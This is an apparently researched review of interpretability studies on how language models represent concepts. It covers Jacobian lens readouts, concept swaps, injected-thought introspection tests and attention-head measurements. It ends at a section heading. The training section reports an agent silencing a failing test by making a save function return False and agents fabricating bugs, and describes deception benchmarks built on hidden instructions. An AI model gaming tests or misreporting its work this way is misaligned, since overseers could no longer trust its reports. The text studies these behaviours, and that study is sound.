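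Chen and colleagues tested connection strengths in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed a component's output from the input to later attention layers or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.96. They also looked for a circuit earlier researchers found in GPT-2 by patching. After a text in which Alice and Bob visit a shop and Bob hands someone a drink, the circuit supplies "Alice", the name that appears only once. For three known connections, the right kind of head appeared at least 95% of the time, with a median rank of 3 or better. These rankings leave out the first layer's heads, which got a lot of credit on every prompt.

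To find out why, the team used control prompts in which no name repeats. The heads known to matter for the task appeared much less often among the credited components, while the first layer's share barely changed. Its heads provide constant background support for every prediction. A component can therefore contribute to an output without being responsible for what is specific about it. Separating the two took a well-matched control prompt, which not every task offers. On the arithmetic prompt, UNPACK could trace 49 back through particular heads and neurons to the digits, but it would not label any intermediate step as "doubled".

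Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, attribute predictions directly to input tokens. They take the Jacobian J_t of the final vector with respect to the embedding of token t, and measure its effect along a chosen output direction v:

influence of token t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖

One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. Choosing the unembedding row for "49" as v measures influence on that answer's logit. Fisher Scope instead chooses the direction in which a small change to the final vector alters the whole set of next-token probabilities the most. It finds this direction from the Fisher information matrix:

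F = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U

where p is the list of probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the middle part reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Small changes therefore matter most where the model is undecided. This makes Fisher Scope useful for translation, where several next words may be equally good.

The researchers tested the scores by blanking out the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring how far the correct word's log-probability fell. They used six open models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. Fisher Scope did at least as well as two older gradient methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, usually by a small margin, even though it doesn't use the correct word to compute its scores. The scores are first-order estimates,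 and because they are lengths, which have no sign, they can't show whether a token made a prediction more or less likely.

Scores for input tokens also leave out the intermediate steps. A model could reach 49 by adding 4 and 17, doubling the result and adding 7, or by doubling 4 and 17 separately and adding 8, 34 and 7. Both routes use the same four numbers from the prompt, and small changes to those numbers would affect the answer equally, so the scores can't be used to determine which route the model took. Replacing 21 with 63 inside the network changed the answer to 133, which is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 can double the sum as a single number.

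## What a model can report about its internal concepts

In the arithmetic and spider experiments, researchers learned about a model's unspoken concepts from its answers to other questions. They can also ask the model directly what it has in mind and compare the reply with its activations. The Jacobian lens should do well on this test, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that promote particular words. Experiments whose results don't follow from this definition are more informative.

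### Changing the sport a model is thinking of

In the simplest experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is prompted to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" appears strongly in a late layer's readout at the colon just before the answer, and the model answers "Soccer". When the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors are swapped at every token position, the model answers "Rugby".

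Gurnee and colleagues ran the experiment in fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. They compared the order of ten candidate answers in the readout with their order in the model's output. The two orders were usually highly correlated, and more so in later layers. For the swaps, they drew targets at random from the same category but excluded any already among the model's ten most likely answers. The target rose into the top five in 88% of trials.

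Anthropic concludes that the model reads its answer from the J-space. The swap does show that the J-space affects the answer rather than only reflecting it. But adding the "Rugby" vector just before the model names a sport should favor that answer even if the model stores its choice somewhere else.

An ordinary swap also can't show whether later layers use a concept or merely pass it on. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test that separates the two. They built a small language model in which one module stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and the two exchange information only through a shared channel. In one text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers asked where the football was in the first text, but replaced the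 first module's message with its message from the second text. The answer then depends on how the receiving module handles the message:

| What the receiving module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | room |
| Passes on an answer that the message already contains | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital |

Four models of this design gave the third kind of answer in 97% of cases. He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their data. One passed answers on and the other combined information, but accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same result for both. The sport experiment is an ordinary swap in this sense, because "Rugby" is the expected answer whether the model passes answers on or combines information. The spider swap is more informative, because passing on "ant" would not produce "6".

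### Which part of a concept drives the report

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether representations of a concept outside the J-space change the model's report as effectively as those inside it. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part, after scaling all the edits to the same size.

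| What the researchers exchanged | Trials on which the target reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| J-space components of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |
| Remainders, with the relevant J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The experiment scales the J-space component and the remainder to the same size, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes at its natural size. A J-space component with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about a quarter of the vector's length, while the remainder has 97% of it. Equalizing them therefore enlarges the J-space component almost four times as much as the remainder.

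The method also accounts for part of the gap. Sparse decomposition leaves a remainder roughly at right angles to the J-lens vectors it selects. In the earlier toy case, the remainder (0.5, −0.5) and the selected vector (1, 1) had an inner product of zero. So if the 16 vectors for rugby include the one for "Rugby", the remainder's average first-order effect on that word is close to zero by construction.

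The definition does not guarantee the rest, because it concerns small changes averaged over ordinary text, and these were large edits to an unusual prompt. Later layers could also have derived "Rugby" from the remainder, which makes up more than 90% of the vector's variance, and then written the word's own vector. They seem to have done so on at most 5% of trials. The clamped result is weaker evidence than it looks, because here too the clamp keeps the original concept in place while blocking the new one.

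The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the focus on reportability is built into the mathematics, since the whole analysis derives from Jacobians. Gurnee and colleagues themselves expect some relationship between the readout and the model's words "by construction". The objection is strongest for the sport swap, where the edit promotes the same word that counts as a success.

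Two outside groups repeated the report swaps on Qwen3.6-27B. Wang and Reid brought the target into the top five on 69% of trials and into first place on 49%. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes his effect as weak but positive. Nanda fitted his lens on 25 passages, while Wang and Reid fitted theirs on 1,000, which may explain some of the difference. The two groups may also have scored the swaps differently.

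### Reporting an injected thought

A model that is about to name a sport has already prepared its answer. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model could report a concept it was not about to say, by adapting a protocol from earlier research on introspection. They tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and ask what, if anything, it detects. They also write the start of the reply, in which the model claims to have detected a thought, so it only has to name the thought.

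Without any injection, Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer was "elephant". The word was already a top entry in the readout at the comma after "If so" in the question, which suggested that the model was naming whatever was in its J-space at that point. To test this, the researchers added a single J-lens vector at every token of the user's message. When they injected the vector for "lightning", the model reported a thought about lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one on most trials. The researchers did not edit the positions in the reply, so attention must have carried the information there.

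Gurnee and colleagues used the other positions in the reply as a control. The injection made "lightning" likely after the opening quotation mark, where the reported thought goes, but did not make the model output it earlier in the reply. They take this as evidence that a J-lens vector makes a concept available for report without forcing the model to output it. However, almost any noun fits after that quotation mark, while "lightning" would rarely fit elsewhere in the sentence. An injection that slightly raised the word's probability at every position could therefore produce the same pattern.

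Splitting the concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder gave similar results to the swaps. At its most effective strength, the J-space component produced reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times that strength, and almost none under the clamp.

These results are open to an objection that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes to Morris and Plunkett, who call it causal bypassing. An intervention may cause an accurate-looking report without acting through the internal state that the report describes. For example, a vector that promotes the word "lightning" could make the model answer "lightning" even if it detected nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses the possible reply that noticing an injection at all is a stronger test, because a vector for lightning has no direct connection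 to the idea of having been injected. But Anthropic's researchers wrote the part of the answer that reports noticing an injection, so their experiment tests only whether the model can name the thought.

Asking a small model whether it notices an injection can be misleading, because steering can make "Yes" more likely regardless of the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* checked for this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and concluded that yes-or-no detection questions were unreliable for models of this kind. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used a more careful design, steering a model only during the first turn of a conversation and asking about the injection in the second, after the steering was removed. Answers to unrelated control questions shifted less than answers about the injection.

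In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a test in which the correct answer is unrelated to the injected concept. They added a concept vector at one of ten labeled positions in a prompt, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the changed position or answer "none". A vector for lightning injected at the sixth position, for example, does not directly make the answer "6" more likely. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position on 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The team used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials,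 so the rates for other concepts are probably lower.

Researchers traced the model's reports to two small groups of attention heads. One group, in the middle layers, affected whether the model reported any change. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helped select the position. When the researchers combined the two groups' outputs from runs with injections at different positions, the model usually named the position from the run that supplied the later heads' outputs. When they reset the middle-layer heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried the position. These models can report that something inside them has changed, at least for favorable concepts, but the task doesn't test whether they can identify the concept.

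Naming an injected concept seems to depend heavily on the model. Wang and Reid injected 101 concepts into Qwen3.6-27B, and the best ranked only 173rd among possible next tokens, although swaps worked well in the same model. In Huginn-0125, swaps succeeded on 98% of trials, but none of 97 injected concepts became reportable. Only Ouro-2.6B named injected concepts, giving the right one as its first choice 31% of the time. Wang and Reid point out that Ouro's developers trained it to produce readable output at several depths, but the three models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Changing a report that a model is already preparing is clearly easier than getting it to report something new.

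### Holding a concept in mind on request

If the J-space holds what a model is thinking about, instructions to think about something should change its contents. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top entry in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. Words such as "imagine" and "focused" also appeared, and in the last layers the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same place went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". The model copied the sentence without mentioning fruit or numbers.

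The main experiment compared instructions to focus on a concept, instructions to ignore it, and prompts that didn't mention it. The concept almost never appeared in the readout without a mention. It appeared on a substantial fraction of trials under the focus instruction and on fewer under the ignore instruction. This looks like good evidence of control, but mentioning a concept could bring it to mind without any instruction. The team therefore added prompts that only named the concept, along with others that forbade the model to think about it. For the concept and arithmetic tasks, the results were as follows:

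| What the prompt says about the concept | How often the concept tops the readout |
|---|---|
| Nothing | almost never |
| It is irrelevant to the task | sometimes, but well below the rate for a bare mention |
| Its name, with no instruction | on most trials |
| Do not think about it | about as often as with a bare mention |
| Concentrate on it | slightly more often than with a bare mention |

Merely mentioning a concept therefore explains most of the effect of telling the model to concentrate on it. Calling the concept irrelevant pushes it well below the rate for a bare mention, although both prompts name it, and this is better evidence of control. Mention also can't fully explain the individual examples, because the model must have inferred the words "orange", "nine" and "seven", which were not in the instructions.

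The model's failure to obey "do not think about it" resembles the white bear effect, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often. In another experiment with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence on nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, from before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the rates were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trained model registers its own lapse. But they haven't shown that the lapse causes these words, and the prohibition alone might produce them.

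The models also had some success at a harder task, silently counting the characters in each line of a text. After a line of 40 characters, the readout included "forty" along with near misses such as 39 and 41. Performance depended strongly on the wording of the request, with 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers correct in Claude Opus 4.5.

On Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid found the topic among the top five entries on 38% of trials when the model was told to focus on it, compared with 7% in both the control and suppression conditions. This supports the effect of focusing but shows no white bear effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more likely to appear. Nanda reports moderate success on the same model. He was surprised that the instructions worked at all and has no good explanation for why they did.

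### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

A question can change the readout even if it doesn't name a concept to focus on. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied a suitable adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model used the grammatical information in both cases, but the word "adjective" entered the J-space only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

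This suggests that the model represents a property's name separately from the property itself. To test this directly, the team told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. If the model then processed the code as Python, "python" in the readout would be part of a broader change in how it represented the text. But the model might instead add the word without changing how it represents the code.

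The researchers measured both possibilities at the code's tokens. They tracked how strongly "python" appeared in the readout and built a linear probe from the average difference between activations on real Python and on other code. They removed the probe's J-space component so that the two measures would not overlap. They repeated this for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each.

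Telling the model to imagine a property that the text lacked typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations but moved the probe by at most about one. Texts that had the property moved the probe by three to six. The readout can also omit a property that the model has registered. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list.

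Removing the J-space component stops the probe from measuring the added word itself but doesn't guarantee that the rest of the activation will stay the same, so the probe's stability is an empirical result. The result is narrow, because the researchers built the probe from real examples and it may respond mainly to surface features such as Python's syntax, which imagining Python wouldn't add to JavaScript. The instruction also contains the word "Python", and merely mentioning a word has a strong effect, so imagining may contribute little to the change in the readout.

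### Training what a model would say if asked

The experiments so far edit or prompt a trained model, but Gurnee and colleagues also derived a prediction about training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training that changes what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves when it isn't asked to. They call their method for testing this prediction counterfactual reflection training.

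The researchers collected ten thousand task prompts from environments used to train Claude and had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each task. They cut the transcripts off at random points, some after the model had done something wrong and others when it might be about to. After each transcript they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and asked it to write a reflection of two to four paragraphs based on the relevant ones. In one example, the model has silenced a failing test by making a form's save function return False, and the reflection describes this as deceptive.

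They then removed the principles and fine-tuned Haiku on the transcript, the question and the answer, counting prediction errors only on the answer. This trained Haiku to produce good reflections but never showed it better behavior in the tasks themselves.

The researchers tested the trained model on two benchmarks without prompting it to reflect. In the first, the model writes a short progress report after each of 27 long transcripts in which an agent has failed to find a software bug and has created one by editing the code. The second has 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a medical consultant who must push traditional remedies over evidence-based ones. A language model graded five responses per case from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). Training cut the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first benchmark and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second. On the first, the model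 mainly improved by admitting the fabrication outright instead of leaving it for a careful reader to notice. On the second, it more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the readout on the test prompts, before the model had written anything. This nearly follows from the lens's definition, because the lens measures what a model is disposed to say and the training changed that disposition. To test whether these representations also affect behavior, the team took the ethics and reflection words that had risen most, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second, and removed their J-lens vectors from both the original and the trained model.

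| Benchmark and condition | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, intact | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fabrication, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Deception, intact | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Deception, vectors removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the fabrication benchmark, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged. The deception result is weaker. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model's rose by 0.10, so much of the increase may be unrelated to the training. Measured by the difference between the two models, about three quarters of the improvement remained after the ablation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this remaining improvement depends on J-space contents missing from their word list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

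The ablation may also work by making an admission harder for the trained model to write, without changing its earlier reasoning. Nanda warns that in similar experiments where the model writes text, removing a word's vector makes that word harder to say, which changes everything the model writes afterward. An honest progress report is likely to need words such as "honest" and "truth".

Nanda calls the training result "very cool" but "not much evidence of the paper's main claims", since other theories of how models work could have led to the same experiment. Fine-tuning on thousands of passages in favor of honesty might make a model more honest whether or not it reasons in the J-space. Training a second model on the same reflections, but attached to unrelated transcripts, would help distinguish these explanations. If its honesty improved just as much, the gain would not depend on what the model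 was disposed to say in a particular situation. Both benchmarks contain only cases where something is wrong, so they don't measure whether the training made the model too ready to refuse legitimate instructions or confess to things it hadn't done.

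## One concept read by many tasks, layers and positions

Each swap described so far changed the answer to a single question. A model that names rugby after a swap may use one representation of rugby for every task, or a separate one for each kind of task. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can make the same edit under several different questions. They can also examine the model's weights to see whether later layers and positions are set up to read the edited vector.

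### Swapping France for China

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses prompts that name France and require different facts about it, such as "the capital of France is". For every prompt, the researchers make the same edit, swapping the amounts of the "France" and "China" J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of middle layers.

| What the prompt asks for | Answer for France | Answer implied by China |
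|---|---|---|
| Capital | Paris | Beijing |
| Main language | French | Chinese |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Currency | euro | yuan |

After the edit, the model answered as if the country were China. The edit doesn't specify whether the answer should be a city or a continent, so later layers must combine the new country with the question. The result is also evidence against the model having a separate copy of France for each kind of question.

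The "China" vector might instead overlap with the vectors for "Beijing", "Asia" and "yuan", so that the question selects one of them. The timing evidence against this kind of explanation came from two-step prompts and may not apply to prompts that name the country. If the explanation is right, the model would still use the same vector for all four questions, but the vector would already contain the answers instead of representing a country whose properties the model looks up.

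The full test covers countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four concepts in each category. Each concept can replace any of the other three, which gives 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. A swap counts as a success only if the answer implied by the new concept becomes the model's top prediction. Wang and Reid repeated the test on other models, including Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times.

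| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 | 40 of 96 |
| Numbers | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Total | 76 of 192 (40%) | 73 of 192 (38%) |

On Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid's swaps succeeded 80 times (42%). Overall success rates are similar across three quite different models, and the two with published breakdowns have the same best and worst categories. Ouro answered only 42 of the 64 unedited prompts correctly, so some of its failures are probably due to missing knowledge.

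When a swap failed in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer was usually still the correct one for the original concept, and the new concept's answer often appeared further down the list. This suggests that many of the edits were in the right direction but too weak. Doubling the edit strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 in Sonnet 4.5, but cut it from 73 to 14 in Ouro.

The most useful result is the difference between categories, which the overall rate of 40% doesn't show. For countries, one pair of vectors redirected answers to four different questions almost every time, but the same procedure never worked for numbers at normal strength.

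### Why the number swaps failed

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was weak in the lens before the edit. They measured the concept's strength by its workspace loading, the cosine between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the positions of the concept's name and of the answer. Countries had the highest loading and numbers the lowest.

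This link is partly arithmetic, because the size of a swap depends on how much more of the source concept than the target the activation contains. If the activation contains 5 units of "France" and none of "China", the swap adds 5 units of the difference between their vectors. If it contains half a unit of "seven" and none of "four", the swap adds only half a unit of the difference. A swap at low loading is therefore a small edit, which may fail even if the model uses the vector.

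Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the low loading of numbers. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words. In the second case, many tasks could still share one representation of "seven", but the lens would have the wrong vector for it.

Nanda gives a reason to take the first explanation seriously. A common direction is useful when many circuits produce and use a concept, much as a common interface is useful for programs. It isn't needed when only one circuit writes the concept and only one other reads it. Narrow circuits of this kind could handle small-number facts, whereas a model uses countries in many ways.

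In the arithmetic experiment, however, swapping 21 for 63 did change the answer, so at least some numbers must lie partly along their J-lens vectors. But the model had computed 21 itself, and swapping the numbers 4 and 17, which appeared in the prompt, had essentially no effect. The number words in the present test also appear in the prompt. Models may represent numbers they have read differently from numbers they have computed, though neither experiment was designed to check this.

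Results from models that process both images and text give the second explanation some support. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) represented each concept with a set of words instead of its name alone. Enlarging the set generally strengthened the effects of their edits, so a single word's vector seems to capture only part of a concept. They also report that editing a concept affected several tasks in models from different families. Their result concerns concepts in general and doesn't show that using more words would make the number swaps work.

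The number swaps may also have failed because the vectors for different numbers are too similar. In Ouro, Wang and Reid measured an average cosine of 0.64 between the J-lens vectors of different numbers, compared with 0.36 for countries. The difference between two vectors of length 1 has length √(2 − 2 × cosine), which is 0.85 for numbers and 1.13 for countries, so swapping two numbers moves the activation less. However, the vectors for months are even more similar, with a cosine of 0.67, and 16 of the 48 month swaps succeeded, so similarity alone cannot explain why every number swap failed.

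### Connections across layers

A swap at every position and in many layers can't identify where the model reads the new concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how strongly individual components respond to J-lens vectors. They began with the MLPs, which process each position separately. For a direction v of length 1 at one layer, they defined its gain in the next layer's MLP as

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(u)‖

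where u ranges over random directions of the same length. A gain of 10 means that the MLP's output is ten times as large for v as for a typical random direction.

The J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 in the early layers, which rose to roughly 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the output. "Workspace layers" is Anthropic's term for the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, where readouts are abstract and persistent. By comparison, the directions that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream had a gain of about 1 at every depth.

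Gurnee and colleagues treat gain as an approximation because an MLP normally receives a whole activation, and the rest of that activation can change its response to v. Gain also measures only the next layer's response. Each layer has its own J-lens vector for "France", so high gain throughout the middle layers means that each MLP responds strongly to the vector from the layer just before it. The residual stream carries each vector to all later layers, but many of them might not respond to it.

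A gain of 10 could come from one neuron that responds very strongly or from a hundred that respond moderately. The researchers examined individual neurons by measuring the cosine between a direction and a neuron's weights. Input weights determine what a neuron responds to, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.

For each neuron, the first measure, called breadth, finds the best-matching direction in a pool with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in adjacent layers. J-lens vectors were the best match for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and for 60% to 65% within them, compared with 50% for an even split. Because breadth counts neurons per group rather than per concept, it doesn't show whether the matches are spread over most J-lens vectors or concentrated on a few.

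The second measure, strength, is calculated separately for each direction:

tail energy(v) = Σ cos²(w_i, v), over neurons with |cos(w_i, v)| > τ

Here w_i is a neuron's weight vector and τ is a threshold that only 0.1% of cosines with random directions exceed. The threshold excludes the many small overlaps that occur in a crowded space but have no function. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a direction has cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.02 with three neurons. Only the first two exceed τ, and their squares sum to 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. If random directions average 0.01, the direction's score is 13 times the baseline.

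J-lens vectors scored well above the baseline for both input and output weights, while directions from individual neurons stayed at baseline. The connections to input weights were strongest in the early workspace layers, and those to output weights were strongest in the later ones. Many neurons seem to respond to these directions soon after the workspace layers begin, while writing along them is most common closer to the output.

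Dehaene and Naccache compare these wide connections to the long-range neurons that belong to the workspace in their theory of the brain. They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own, since it is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

### Attention heads that copy concepts

Only attention can carry a concept from one position to another. A head's copying matrix, W_OV, determines what the head adds at the current position when it attends to an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully.

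They measured strength much as they did for MLPs, dividing the average length of W_OV v over all J-lens vectors v by the average for random directions. To measure faithfulness, which they call label preservation, they passed a vector such as the one for "France" through the head and compared the output with every J-lens vector in the set. The vector scores 1 if "France" is the closest match to the output, ½ if it is the second closest, and so on. They then compared the average score over all vectors with the same score for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets no credit.

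The researchers ranked heads by how strongly and how accurately they copy concepts, then used the worse of each head's two ranks so that a head had to do well on both. They called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads", and most of these were in the first half of those layers.

Picking the best 1% of heads would produce high scores even if the differences between heads were random, so Gurnee and colleagues chose the best 1% separately for each comparison set. One set contained the J-lens vectors after a single random rotation was applied to all of them, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them but points them in unrelated directions. The best heads for the rotated vectors scored well below the best heads for the real ones on both measures.

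In a related calculation, J-lens vectors connect strongly to the weights that determine what these heads copy, and more weakly to the weights that determine where they attend. This suggests that attention moves J-space content between positions more than it uses that content to decide which positions to read.

The researchers set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero to test whether these heads matter when the model runs. As a control, they did the same to equally large sets of random heads from the same layers.

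| Measurement | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 25 highest-ranked J-lens tokens that remain in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions at which the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected thought (0.54 with all heads) | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |

The first result is the least surprising, since the researchers chose heads that copy J-lens vectors and then used the same vectors to measure the damage. The drop in reports is more informative, because attention has to carry the injected concept from the user's message to the reply. Removing 1% of the heads in the workspace layers eliminated most of these reports, while removing random heads did no harm.

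The model's next-token predictions changed very little, so most ordinary predictions don't depend on these heads. But an injected thought is artificial and involves only one task. A closer test of sharing would be to introduce a country early in a text, remove the heads, and later ask about the country's capital, language and currency.

### Is high gain built into the lens?

A commenter on Anthropic's announcement argued that the lens should, by construction, pick out a kind of buffer for words the model may soon use. A similar objection applies to the measurements of MLP gain. A J-lens vector is the direction that most increases a word's score through the later layers, so those layers can be expected to respond to it.

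One can see the effect by comparing a word's vectors at neighboring layers. If we leave out attention and averaging, the chain rule gives

v_ℓ = v_{ℓ+1} + Mᵀ v_{ℓ+1}

where M is the Jacobian of the next layer's MLP. The second term tilts the vector toward directions to which that MLP responds.

Suppose the residual stream has 100 dimensions, and the MLP's output is three times the first coordinate and doesn't depend on the other 99. If the word's vector at the next layer is (1, 1, …, 1), its vector at the current layer is (4, 1, …, 1). Scaled to length 1, this vector has a gain of about 5.5, compared with 1.5 for (1, 1, …, 1). The formula alone produces most of the gain, since this network shares nothing between tasks. Real MLPs are more complicated, so we can't use this example to estimate how much of the observed factor of 10 arises this way.

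Gain was near 1 in the early layers, even though the researchers used the same formula there. This is weak evidence against the objection, because readouts from those layers are mostly noise, and noisy vectors would have low gain even if the objection were correct.

The rotated vectors don't answer this objection either. They rule out the possibility that any set of vectors with the same lengths and angles would find heads that copy those vectors equally well. But the rotation removes whatever sensitivity the formula builds in, so the comparison can't separate that sensitivity from real sharing. The researchers also used this control only for attention heads, where the same objection applies because the lens averages over effects on later positions, which only attention can produce.

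SAE features make a better control because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, without using the effects of those activations on later layers. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features by how sharply the lens associates each one with a few words. To measure this, they computed the excess kurtosis of each feature's lens scores across the whole vocabulary, which is high when a few scores are far above the rest. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and about 95 if one word in a hundred scores 1 and the others score 0. It was 20.9 for a feature for numeric limits, whose top words were forms of "limit", and 0.3 for a feature for a loop variable in code.

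The features with the highest kurtosis had the highest MLP gain, and those in the bottom half were close to the random baseline. The neuron measurements followed the same order. At the peak, 42% of neurons had input weights that best matched a feature from the top 1%, compared with 6% for an equally large sample from the bottom half. An even split among the six groups compared would have been 17%. Some directions learned from the model's activations therefore have high gain too, not only the vectors that the Jacobian formula produced.

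However, the researchers used the lens to sort the features. If J-lens vectors have high gain by construction, features that point in similar directions will tend to have high gain too. Kurtosis depends on the shape of the scores, not their size, so the sorting doesn't directly select features with large effects. But a feature with little consistent effect on the output will tend to have noisy scores without clear peaks, and end up in a low-kurtosis group anyway.

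In the early workspace layers, the top 1% of features had higher gain than the J-lens vectors themselves, which is harder to explain as an effect of the formula. If the features' gain came only from resembling J-lens vectors, we would expect it to be lower. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features lie closer than the J-lens vectors to the directions the model uses, because the lens is limited to single tokens. Noise in the averaged Jacobian could also have reduced the J-lens vectors' gain, so the comparison is only suggestive.

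A stricter control would replace the unembedding rows with random vectors before multiplying by the averaged Jacobian. These directions would have the same built-in sensitivity to later layers but no connection to particular words. If J-lens vectors still had much higher gain than these directions, the formula could not account for the difference.

The measurements of output weights largely avoid the problem. The Jacobian at a given layer describes what happens after that layer, so the definition of J-lens vectors doesn't require earlier neurons and heads to write along them, but they do so more than chance would predict. Some of this writing may only prepare the next word, since for neurons it peaks in the later workspace layers.

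The France swaps also avoid it, because the definition of the "China" vector doesn't guarantee that a question about the continent will produce "Asia". They are better evidence than the gain measurements that tasks share a concept. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate concepts in some common space, but is not convinced by all the finer claims about its structure and suspects some may not hold in other models. The experiments he lists from his replication on Qwen3.6-27B do not include the measurements of gain, neurons or attention heads.

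## Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

A model that keeps widely useful concepts in the J-space may still do many tasks without using it. For example, a model has to detect that a text is Spanish to continue it, but this task is so common in training that the model may have circuits for it that don't use a general-purpose representation of "Spanish". Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and contrast it with flexible processing, in which the model reports a piece of information or combines it with whatever the prompt asks for. Their experiments keep the information the same and change the task.

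### A Spanish passage

The researchers gave Claude a short passage whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the "Spanish" and "French" J-lens vectors at the question's tokens.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
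| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language the model named and the answers it inferred from that language changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so "Spanish" appeared even while the model wrote Spanish, although the writing did not seem to depend on it.

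The location of the swap limits this conclusion. The swap left the passage's tokens alone, so the model could still attend to everything it had computed there. Claude may have flagged the French sentence while reading it, and a continuation can draw on the Spanish words in the passage. The model could also have looked back at the passage to name the language, but it didn't, so the tasks do differ in what they use from the question's tokens. This experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep writing Spanish after a swap at every position.

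### Counting characters without a number in the readout

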